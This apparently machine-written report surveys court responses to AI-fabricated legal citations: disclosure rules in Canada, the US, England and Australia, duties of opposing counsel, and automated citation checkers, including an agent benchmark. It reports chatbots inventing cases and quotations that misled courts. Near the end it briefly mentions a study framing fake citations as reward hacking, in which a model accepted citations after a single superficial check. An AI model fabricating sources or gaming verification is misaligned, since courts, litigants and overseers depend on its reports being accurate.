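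Harsher penalties are also a poor way to reach people who don't know they are taking a risk. A plain warning on the filing form, with links to CourtListener or CanLII, would probably do more good than a longer list of sanctions, because it would reach many people who will never read Rule 2.515. Florida's companion order leaves its courts free to give such a warning.

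## Rules that require people to disclose AI use

In Florida, the signer's promise about citations applies however the signer found them. Many other courts also require filers to say whether AI helped write the document. Disclosure is a statement that the filer used AI, while certification is a promise that the contents are accurate. A lawyer can disclose AI use and still cite an invented case, or can truthfully certify a brief that a chatbot mostly wrote.

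Courts want disclosure for two reasons. Having to identify which paragraphs came from AI may prompt the filer to check them, and it tells the opponent and the court where to look. In CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*, Paul Crampton, then chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, said that a warning would lead readers to examine each citation more carefully. Without one, they tend to assume that a case exists because a lawyer cited it.

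### Canada's Federal Court

Canada's Federal Court reviews decisions of the national government, and most of its cases concern immigration. It provides the best test of disclosure rules so far, because one rule has covered the whole court since 2023 and its judges have said publicly how many people complied.

The Federal Court issued its first notice on AI use on December 20, 2023. The notice required anyone who used AI to create new content in a document for the court to say so in the first paragraph. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) gives the suggested wording: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document".

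Chief Justice Crampton revised the Federal Court's notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), on May 7, 2024, mostly to settle questions that the court's AI working group had raised about the declaration, according to the E-TIPS Newsletter. The sample declaration now adds "at paragraphs 20-30", so that readers know which part to check. A filer must make the declaration when the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI was used only to suggest changes to, or critique, a text that a human wrote and then revised by hand. The notice doesn't apply to voice recognition or document editing software. It also excludes expert reports, because the court understood that its code of conduct already called for experts to describe any AI use in their methodology.

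The notice applies equally to lawyers and unrepresented litigants. The court reasoned that lawyers already have professional duties, but it would be unfair to put extra AI duties only on people without lawyers. A lawyer who takes over a case must make "best efforts" to find out whether earlier documents contain AI content. The court promised that a declaration would not, in itself, count against anyone.

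The declaration does not certify that anyone checked the content. The notice urges people to verify AI output and reminds them that the signer is responsible for accuracy, but those duties apply with or without a declaration.

The co-author test is harder to apply than it sounds. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, explained the test. Copying a chatbot's text into a submission or using AI to translate a document requires a declaration, but using a grammar checker or legal research software does not. A lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after confirming that every case is real. That seems to go further than the notice, since the lawyer may read those cases and write the whole argument personally.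 It is also hard to reconcile with the exemption for research software, now that many research products contain generative AI.

Diner suggested that filers ask whether AI is doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Read literally, that question would cover proofreading, which he said nobody needs to declare.

### Three or four declarations

Almost nobody complied with the rule. By early November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. It had published the videos to explain the rule, but Diner's had only a little over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it a few days later. Crampton told CBA National that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in all of 2024 declared AI use, or about one in 7,000 at most.

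Crampton offered three possible explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. The first is hard to believe, because he told Schmitz in October 2025 that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*).

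The two figures are not directly comparable, because a lawyer who uses AI to summarize emails can truthfully raise a hand and have nothing to declare. The 28,000 "filings" are probably new cases rather than individual documents, since CBA National reports more than 24,000 immigration filings alone that year, close to the number of cases Diner expected. Some of those cases may have contained no AI text at all, but if only 1% of the 28,000 had included something the notice covers, the court should have received about 280 declarations. On that assumption, fewer than 2% of the people who had to make a declaration did so.

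In October 2025, Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use and called this "disconcerting", but he gave no new count. The Federal Court has kept the rule, and its AI policy page, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still directs parties to the 2024 notice and the videos. The Canadian Press' *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026) shows that Diner had become chief justice by August 2026, so a change of course seems unlikely.

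### How the court finds out

The court first penalized a lawyer personally for undisclosed AI use in *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration case. The applicants' lawyer had asked for more time and for permission to add new evidence. The court could not find some of the authorities he cited and told him to supply copies. He described the missing cases as "mis-cited", according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025). The court issued several directions before he disclosed that he had used Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, and had not checked its output. Two of the cases did not exist. The tool had also produced a false legal test for admitting new evidence and cited a real but unrelated case to support it.

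Associate Judge Catherine Moore called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool for counsel to use", provided that the lawyer declares its use and a human verifies the output. She objected most to the lawyer's delay in explaining, which she said amounted to an attempt to mislead the court, and wrote that she might have been more sympathetic if the lawyer had explained after the first request. In a follow-up decision she ordered the lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Crampton called the order a signal to the profession and said the court would not hesitate to order larger sums or begin contempt proceedings.

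An unrepresented respondent fared somewhat worse a few weeks later in the Federal Court's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025). He had cited "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777", which does not exist. He admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but said he had mistyped the reference to a real *Fontaine* case. Justice Simon Fothergill rejected this explanation because the real case has nothing to do with the point the respondent was arguing. The respondent already knew about the disclosure rule because a federal labor board had pointed it out in an earlier case, in which he had misrepresented more than 30 authorities. He still had not made the declaration. The judge removed his motion papers from the court file and ordered him to pay $500.

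In both cases the undeclared AI use came to light because someone could not find a cited case, so in practice the court has enforced its disclosure rule against people who had already failed to check their citations. A lawyer who lets AI write half a brief, checks every authority and declares nothing breaks the same rule but will almost certainly never be caught. Writing style is a poor guide to AI use, because the signs listed in Hicks Morley's *Raising the Bar*, such as an odd tone, wordiness and repetition, are also common in briefs written by humans. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026), Canadian judges say that filings have become cleaner and longer, and take more work to verify.

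### Standing orders in the United States

American judges began with orders for their own courtrooms. In May 2023, as the fake cases in *Mata* were making news, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas told lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a human would check anything it had drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. In June, Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia ordered lawyers and unrepresented litigants to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation.

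Later orders require more detail. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an English consultation paper, quotes a May 2025 order by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, who sits in the same federal court as Baylson. Under the order, filers must disclose any use of generative AI, identify exactly which portions it generated, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified each citation, as Rule 11 requires. Arteaga warned that anyone who ignored the order could face a fine or a referral to the state bar.

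The Council found that the American rules are mainly concerned with accuracy, confidentiality and professional accountability. Many orders require both disclosure of AI use and a certification that repeats a duty Rule 11 already imposes. The federal court for northern Texas is an exception. Since September 2024, its local rules have required anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The presiding judge can ask which parts were prepared with AI, but the disclosure rule does not require a promise about citations.

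The early orders often did not distinguish generative AI from other AI. Baylson's order referred to artificial intelligence in general and covered its use "in any way". Spelling checkers and Westlaw's search rankings both use some form of AI, so a lawyer who read the order literally would have had to disclose AI use in nearly every case. Arteaga's order covers only generative AI, although it abbreviates that phrase as "A.I." Judge Michael Newman in Ohio went further and banned the use of AI to prepare filings, except for information from legal and internet search engines. That exception made sense when search engines returned lists of links, but Google and Westlaw now also generate answers, so it may allow some of the output that the ban was meant to keep out.

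The orders also differ between judges, even in the same courthouse, so a lawyer has to look up each judge's requirements before filing. Florida's Supreme Court gave this as its reason for replacing local disclosure orders with a single promise about citations. No American court appears to have published a count of disclosures like Crampton's, so nobody can say whether the more detailed orders work better than Canada's notice.

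### The rule that the Fifth Circuit rejected

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for all its cases. Lawyers and unrepresented litigants would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. The court could have struck a document with a false certificate and sanctioned the person who signed it.

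After public comment, the court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt the rule "at this time". It reminded lawyers and litigants that existing rules already require them to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse conduct that otherwise deserved a sanction.

The Fifth Circuit's proposal was mostly about certification, but it would also have revealed AI use, because signers who could not truthfully choose the "no AI" option would have had to choose the other one. When the court dropped the proposal, it gave up that information, but the underlying duty remained. The decision didn't bind the circuit's trial courts on this question, and one of them, the northern Texas court, adopted its own disclosure rule less than three months later.

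### England's split between evidence and argument

England's Civil Justice Council has examined the question more thoroughly than any American court. Its working group, chaired by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published proposals in February 2026, an update on the responses to them on June 30, and a final report with 15 recommendations on October 29.

In February the group proposed no new duty for statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defense, or for skeleton arguments, which outline legal arguments in writing. These documents would only need to name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Experts would have to explain how they had used AI and name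 the tools. Purely administrative uses, such as transcription and spellchecking, would be exempt in all these documents.

The final report kept this division but changed the details. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) explains that the witness, instead of the lawyer, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. The rule would apply to witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did. The statements lawyers often sign on procedural matters would be exempt unless the lawyer was acting as a witness of fact. According to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026), the declaration would not ban any particular tool, because the group cared about the effect on the evidence.

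Under the proposals from the Civil Justice Council's group, experts would declare if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their report, and give enough information for the other side and the court to test it. The group rejected a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in pleadings or legal argument, and a duty to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It also rejected requiring parties to ask permission before using AI. The proposals are advice to the committee that writes the civil procedure rules, and bind no one unless the committee adopts them.

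The reason for treating evidence differently from legal argument is that readers can check legal argument against public sources, but have no such source for a witness's memory. If a skeleton argument cites a case, the opponent can look up the case and see whether it supports the point, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. But suppose a witness tells a lawyer, "I think the light was red," and AI software changes this to "The light was red." The court cannot tell from reading the new sentence that the witness was unsure.

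English rules require witness statements to use the witness's own words as far as practicable. Lawyers usually write the statements, and in the business courts a statement may not go beyond the lawyer's record of what the witness said. The Civil Justice Council pointed out that unless someone has to keep notes or a recording of the interview, a statement prepared with AI could mislead the court. A declaration about AI use is a weak protection against this, but it may be the only one for many statements.

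Expert evidence falls in between. An expert may have good reasons to use AI, such as searching a large set of documents, and can still form an independent opinion. But the court relies on the expert's judgment, so it needs to know how much of the opinion came from the software. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it much weight. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, which the Council cites, 20% had used AI in that role.

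In November 2026, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a member of the working group, urged experts to start disclosing AI use without waiting for a rule. She expected a declaration to cover the method and why AI was suitable for it, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, makes a similar distinction between evidence and legal argument. It requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. Someone who uses AI for written legal submissions must instead verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

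The main disclosure rules and proposals compare as follows.

| Court or body | Documents covered | What the filer must state about AI | Promise about citations as well? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Court of Canada | Most documents prepared for a case, except expert reports | That AI generated content, and in which paragraphs | No | In force since December 2023, revised May 2024 |
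| Federal court for northern Texas | Briefs | That the filer used generative AI; which parts, if the judge asks | No | In force since September 2024 |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | All papers filed in his cases | Use of generative AI, the portions, the tool and how the filer used it | Yes | Issued May 2025 |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Affidavits and witness statements | That AI did not generate the content | Only in written submissions prepared with AI | In force |
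| Civil Justice Council, England | Statements by witnesses of fact; expert reports | Witnesses: that AI did not generate or influence the substance. Experts: how AI did so, if it did | No | Recommended October 2026 |

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to requiring disclosure of AI use in legal argument is that disclosure does not show whether the argument is accurate. A carefully checked paragraph drafted by AI is safer than one a person wrote carelessly. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman wrote in response to the Canadian notice that he saw no cogent reason for a declaration once a human had properly verified the content.

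Supporters can reply that readers have little time and need to know where to spend it. Diner said that a declaration lets law clerks and the other side's lawyers investigate, and he hoped the lawyers would do most of the checking. This would work well if few filings used AI and the people who used it said so. But if more than half of lawyers used AI and all disclosed it, the warning would appear on so many documents that it would hardly narrow the search. If only the most conscientious disclose, which is closer to what happened in Canada, the warning may point readers toward the filings that least need checking. Opposing lawyers might also be wrongly reassured by a brief without a declaration.

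The breadth of disclosure rules is a growing problem. The Civil Justice Council wrote in its consultation paper that it may soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI, because so many legal tools contain it. Some people do not know that they are using it. The English prosecutor whose false case apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search may not have known. Courts have tried to solve this by asking about AI's role in the content instead of listing products. Canada's "co-author" and England's "generated or influenced" both take this approach, but it is unclear how they apply in borderline cases. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers said that even routine preparation and research might count as influence. Before witnesses sign anything, the rule committee will need to settle questions such as whether AI has influenced the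 substance of a statement if the witness read an AI summary of old emails before giving it.

Stigma also discourages disclosure. Canada's Federal Court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but the promise doesn't bind the opponent or the client, and the client may wonder what they are paying for. The declaration is also meant to attract closer scrutiny, so a lawyer who has checked everything gains nothing by making one and runs almost no risk by leaving it out. The low number of declarations is therefore unsurprising, though many lawyers may also not have heard of the notice. Larger costs orders would change the incentives only for people whose citations turn out to be false, and courts can already penalize them for that.

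Smith warned that experts who fail to disclose AI use could face searching questions about it in cross-examination. Hiding it is therefore risky even if every reference is correct. People who write legal briefs rarely have to answer questions under oath about how they wrote them. Witnesses of fact do face cross-examination, so people are more likely to obey the English proposal than the Canadian notice.

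Declarations can also cause disputes. England's Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed the February proposal on witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. The association warned of "satellite litigation", meaning side arguments about whether and how someone used AI, which would add cost and delay. The Council had a similar worry about declarations for pleadings but still recommended them for evidence, where it considered the risk to the court greater.

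A court can avoid much of this by asking only when it has a reason. Singapore does not require a statement in advance, but its courts may ask a filer to declare that any AI use complied with their guidance. Similarly, under the guidance for English judges, a judge can ask an unrepresented litigant what checks they made if a document looks like a chatbot's work. This approach spares careful users, but it depends on a judge or opponent becoming suspicious, so it does little to catch a plausible false citation that nobody has looked up.

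The case for routine disclosure is probably strongest for unrepresented litigants, since courts cannot rely on professional duties to make them check. The Council's consultation paper suggested that a declaration from them would alert the court that the material might be false, although they might ignore the requirement. The final report left the subject for separate and urgent work. Any question about AI use belongs on the filing form, as does a warning about fake citations, but some people will still not answer truthfully. The respondent in *Choi* knew about the rule and admitted using AI when the court asked, but still did not make the declaration.

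## Checks by the opposing side and by court staff

When the signer hasn't checked a filing, the opposing side and the court usually have only the citations themselves to work from.

### How to check a citation by hand

A full check of one citation has five steps.

1. Find the source. The checker enters the reference in Westlaw, Lexis or a free collection such as CourtListener.
2. Match the name to the reference. In *Keaau Development Partnership v. Lawrence* (2025), a Hawaii lawyer cited a case called *Greenspan v. Greenspan*. According to Charlotin's database, the references belonged to other real decisions, and Hawaii has no case with that name.
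3. Look for the quoted words. The appeal brief in *Noland* attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to a 1989 decision, but a word search shows that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.
4. Read enough of the case to confirm that it supports the point. The *Noland* brief also cited *Schimmel v. Levin* on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment.
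5. Confirm that the case is still good law, using a citator such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw. In an Israeli class action, a lawyer who relied on an AI research tool cited a decision that was clearly marked as overturned.

Published timings for this work are hard to find. One hint comes from *Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appeal about a fall on a sidewalk. According to 404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist*, the judges asked the injured woman's lawyer about 13 suspect authorities, and he replied that looking them up would probably take more than 15 minutes. If we assume that the first three steps take three minutes per citation and the last two take ten, a brief with 20 citations would need an hour for the first three steps and more than four hours for the full check. These figures are rough, and a long opinion on an unfamiliar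 subject could take far more than ten minutes to read.

Proving that a case does not exist takes longer than confirming one that does, which takes only one successful search. A failed search may only mean that the writer mistyped a digit or that the database is incomplete, so the checker then has to try the parties' names, other databases and the court's own records. One federal court, quoted in Charlotin's database, did this for a supposed case between Hogan and Allstate Insurance. It could not find the case by its Westlaw number, and the federal courts' electronic filing system had no case between those parties. The court also noted that the file number had too few digits for that district and that no judge there had the initials "JPM".

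A search can also mislead the checker once a real decision has quoted a fake case, as Judge Castel's decision quoted *Varghese*. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), the Seventh Circuit kept the false citations out of its opinion to avoid "memorializing errors".

### What courts expect of opponents

UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that American lawyers must report serious misconduct by other lawyers if they know about it, but do not have to investigate every filing the other side makes. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, add that Rule 11 does not appear to allow sanctions against an opponent who merely missed a fake case. That would change if the opponent cited the same case in a signed response. Even so, several judges have said they expect opponents to check.

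In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a woman claimed that the city had fired her because of discrimination, and the city asked a federal court in Texas to dismiss the claim. Her lawyer's response gave badly wrong references for four cases and misrepresented what they had decided. The only accurate citation was one the city had supplied in its own motion. The court found the errors itself and fined the lawyer $2,500. It added that the city "could have flagged" them in a reply. The court did not think this failure deserved a sanction, but said it "expects all parties to assist in maintaining the integrity of the judicial process". It warned that errors might otherwise go unnoticed and lead to a result the law does not support.

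Two months later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The judges ordered the lawyer who filed it to pay a $10,000 fine to the court but refused to make him compensate the other side. They noted that the opposing lawyers had not alerted them to the false citations and had apparently learned of the problem only from the court's own order. The opposing lawyers had also asked for all their fees without submitting a sworn statement of the amount. The other side still received the ordinary costs of the appeal.

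The judges in *Noland* decided only who should receive money, and the missing statement of fees might have defeated the request anyway. Some commentators read too much into the decision by treating it as creating a new duty. WisBlawg (2025), a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin, read it as faulting the opposing lawyers both for missing the fakes and for not reporting them. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* also calls detection a duty, though it fairly warns that lawyers who miss fabrications may lose the chance to recover their costs.

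Appeal judges criticized opposing lawyers more directly in 2026. In March, the Seventh Circuit admonished an immigration lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* for citing two invented cases and an invented quotation. It added that the government lawyers' failure to catch them "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The false citations mainly supported the standard of review (how closely an appeal court examines the earlier decision). Both sides agreed on that standard, so the government's lawyers had little reason to look up the cases. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) concluded that the decision did not impose a formal duty to check an opponent's work.

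The same court decided *Perez-Castillo* in June. It found 24 false or untraceable quotations and at least seven mislabeled or non-existent cases in an immigrant's brief. Both sides had agreed to skip oral argument, but the court reinstated it to ask about the errors. In its written opinion, the court fined the immigrant's lawyer $5,000 and did not criticize the government. At the hearing, however, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors, and according to UIC Law Library, they thought its diligence could have been better. Some of the false statements could be caught without legal research. For example, the brief said that the immigrant's children were "deeply integrated into local schools", although all of them were over 25.

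The judges in *Landberg* were the bluntest. Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the property owner's lawyer, "it was your responsibility also to alert the court". He answered that he had not noticed the false principle and that he wrote his briefs to respond to specific issues. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the city's defense. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* that the court fined the injured woman's lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. The court criticized the opposing lawyers but did not sanction them.

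Both lawyers' explanations are believable. Lawyers read an opponent's brief mainly to find the arguments they must answer and tend to skim general principles that nobody disputes, so a fabricated case cited for such a principle can easily get past a competent opponent. It is also less likely to change the result than one cited on a disputed point.

### Is a duty on opponents fair?

In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026), Tamara Barago, a practicing lawyer, argues that lawyers can no longer assume an opponent's authorities are real and must vet the other side's filings as well as their own. Opposing lawyers have practical advantages over court staff because they already know the dispute, usually have to read the main cases to answer them, and can help their client by exposing a fake authority. A law clerk has to learn the dispute from scratch and may have many other cases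 waiting.

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a party who did nothing wrong pays for each hour of checking unless a judge orders the other side to reimburse it. Judges sometimes order this. In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), a Utah appeal court made the lawyers responsible for an invented case pay the fees of the opponents who had exposed it. An order against an unrepresented litigant may be harder to collect, but in August 2026 a California appeal court ordered an unrepresented couple to pay the other side's fees, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

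A duty could also waste money when a case has several opponents. In *Landberg*, the property owner and the city would each have paid a lawyer to look up the same 13 authorities, or each might have assumed the other would do it.

A limited duty seems fair. Lawyers should tell the court about any fabrication they notice, and they should look up the cases they are answering, which takes only a few minutes per case. On the rough figures above, making them verify every holding in every brief would mean their clients pay for several hours of work each time because someone else was careless. *Elizondo* is consistent with a limited duty, since under it parties are asked to flag errors but are not penalized for missing them.

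Reporting an error need not take much effort either. In April 2026, lawyers in *In re Prince Global Holdings*, a New York bankruptcy case, noticed false citations in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it. According to the National Law Review, that party then reported the errors to the court and credited the lawyers who had found them.

### Who finds the fabrications

The best-known collections of cases do not show whether opponents or courts find more of the errors. Charlotin's database has no column for who found each error. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers, identified from findings by "opposing counsel and/or the court's own investigation", but she did not separate the two. A 2025 Thomson Reuters search, which found 22 cases in about a month, also combined discoveries by courts and opposing parties.

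The table below is a small sample from Charlotin's database. Of 29 consecutive entries dated May 14 to June 1, 2025, it shows the six that most clearly indicate who found the error. Most of the others contain little or no information about who found it.

| Case | Who filed the false citation | Who appears to have found it | What the entry says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Garner v. Kadince*, Utah | Lawyer | Opponent | Opponents showed that a cited case existed only in ChatGPT's output |
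| *Versant Funding v. Teras*, Florida | Lawyer | Opponent | The other side challenged the citation, and the filer withdrew it |
| *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, Israel | Unrepresented litigant | Judge | The judge checked a quotation from one of her own judgments |
| *Beenshoof v. Chin*, Washington State | Unrepresented litigant | Court | The court searched legal databases and the internet without finding the case |
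| *Keaau v. Lawrence*, Hawaii | Lawyer | Probably the court | The court found that no such Hawaii case existed |
| *Luther v. Oklahoma DHS*, Oklahoma | Unrepresented litigant | Probably the court | The court said that a cited case did not exist |

Six cases are far too few to support a percentage. In the last two, an opponent may have raised the problem first even if the entry doesn't show it. The database probably also undercounts discoveries by opponents, because a filer warned privately can correct the citation before a judge writes about it.

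Both checks have caught fabrications in other reported cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal decided in January 2026, the opponent identified six non-existent cases (opinion on FindLaw). The Tenth Circuit's own review of a brief led a lawyer to admit that ChatGPT had fabricated seven citations (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*). Opinions usually credit "the court" with a discovery, so readers can't tell whether a clerk or a judge made it.

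Judges and court staff can spot a fake more easily when it involves their own court. The Israeli judge in *Vechtel* could compare the quotation with a judgment she had written. The Seventh Circuit was checking cases that the brief had attributed to the Seventh Circuit, and the court that investigated the Hogan case knew how its district numbers its files. Judges and staff don't have this advantage with an obscure decision from another state.

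Courts are also short of time. The *Elizondo* court described its division as one of the busiest in the country, with "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". The Utah court in *Garner* warned that the state's judges can't look up every authority and have to rely on lawyers' checks. In *Noland*, the judges spent "excessive time" trying to track down the invented authorities, and then had to research the legal issues without the help of a proper brief.

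### Where nobody may be checking

In an undefended case, the defendant never responds and the claimant asks for judgment by default, as often happens in consumer debt claims. No opponent reads the filing, so only the court can catch a false citation. The same is true of an urgent request that a judge decides before the other side hears about it.

Having lawyers on both sides does not help if neither side checks. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

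Hoffee and Berman describe a California dispute between Torres and Munoz in which invented cases ended up in a court order. Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in a letter to Torres's lawyer. The judge later told Torres's lawyer to draft the order, and approved the draft though no one had checked the cases. Torres appealed. The appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fictitious cases, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had written the order and never raised the problem.

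When neither side has a lawyer, the opponent may be as unaware of the risk as the person who filed the document, so perhaps nobody will look up the cited cases before the document reaches the court. A clerk with an hour for checking would probably do more good by checking filings in these disputes, or in undefended ones, than by rereading a brief that a well-funded opponent has already examined.

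## Checking citations by software

Software can look up all the citations in an ordinary brief in about the time a clerk needs to look up one. Some programs only do this, while others also use a language model to read the cited cases. Those can catch misquotations and misrepresented holdings, but they wrongly flag many correct citations.

### How an automated checker works

The checker first has to find the citations in the text. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, does this with Eyecite, a program that recognizes the abbreviations for the printed series of American decisions. For example, it picks out "576 U.S. 644" from a sentence about *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case.

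According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service then searches for the reference among about 18.1 million citations and returns a code. The code shows whether it found the case, found no match for a plausible reference, or did not recognize the series, as with "33 Umbrella 422". Another code marks ambiguous references such as "1 H. 150", which could mean reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York. The service handles up to 60 citations a minute. It does not look up statutes or short forms such as "id.", which refers to the previous citation.

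The lookup also returns the case name, which the checker compares with the name in the brief. The comparison has to allow for abbreviations. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a reviewer tried a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker caught the reviewer's made-up citations but also rejected some real ones, including a *Detroit Free Press* case, because the brief had shortened the parties' names.

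These checks require no legal judgment or language model, and they are enough to catch cases that don't exist and names that don't match their references. To catch other kinds of error, the checker has to retrieve the opinion.

Checking a quotation is mostly a text search, though some cases are borderline, such as a brief that has "fact checking" where the court wrote "factchecking". Checking a pinpoint citation also requires a copy of the opinion with page numbers.

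Deciding whether a passage supports the lawyer's claim does need judgment, and checkers use AI for this step. Clearbrief, a commercial product, scores how well each sentence matches its source and flags low scores, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal reports in Chinese, checks whether a source exists, then whether the report describes it faithfully, and only then whether it applies to the point. Checking existence first avoids the work of interpreting fabricated cases.

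A general web search is a poor substitute for the database lookup. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI model with web access but no case-law database checked thousands of citations. It decided on almost half of the legal ones after a single lookup and accepted 90% of those as real. The researchers suspect it often confirmed the case name but not the reference number, so it could have accepted citations where the two didn't match.

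### The Princeton test

The best public test of complete checkers comes from Liu and colleagues, who built a set of 1,300 excerpts with known errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and altered citations in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written descriptions of holdings that the researchers checked by hand. The full set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with an error. The researchers reserved 390 excerpts for the test.

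Five models ran as agents, meaning each chose its own next action. Each could look up a citation, open an opinion, search the text or search the web, in up to 30 steps per excerpt. It also kept a running note of which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

Three measures describe the results:

- *Recall* is the share of the actual errors that the checker flags.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are actual errors.
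- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

A checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall, but it would be useless.

GPT-5 did best of the five models, with a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, which gives an F1 score of 55.0%. Without the search tools, its recall was 58.2%. The researchers later added Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the newer Opus 4.8 model. It missed more errors, with a recall of 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were right, so its F1 score was higher (68.8%).

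| Type of error | GPT-5 agent: share caught | Claude Code with Opus 4.8: share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name does not match reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made sure the citations were false by using reporter series that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". Chatbots' fake citations often use a real series, and a checker then has to work out whether the case is fake or just missing from the database. The misquotations were probably harder to catch than many real ones, because they changed only a word or two, such as "falls within" to "resides within", while the inventions in *Noland* were entire phrases.

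Pinpoints were the weakest category for both systems, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The 3.6% figure for Claude Code is uncertain, with a reported margin of error of 14 points.

GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average. For 37% of the errors it missed, it reached the 30-step limit before finishing the check. Another 31% of the misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. It also wasted steps by repeating searches that had already failed.

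More steps would probably help, but full briefs are much longer than these excerpts, which contain about 3.5 citations each. At the same rate, a brief with 20 citations would need roughly 90 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

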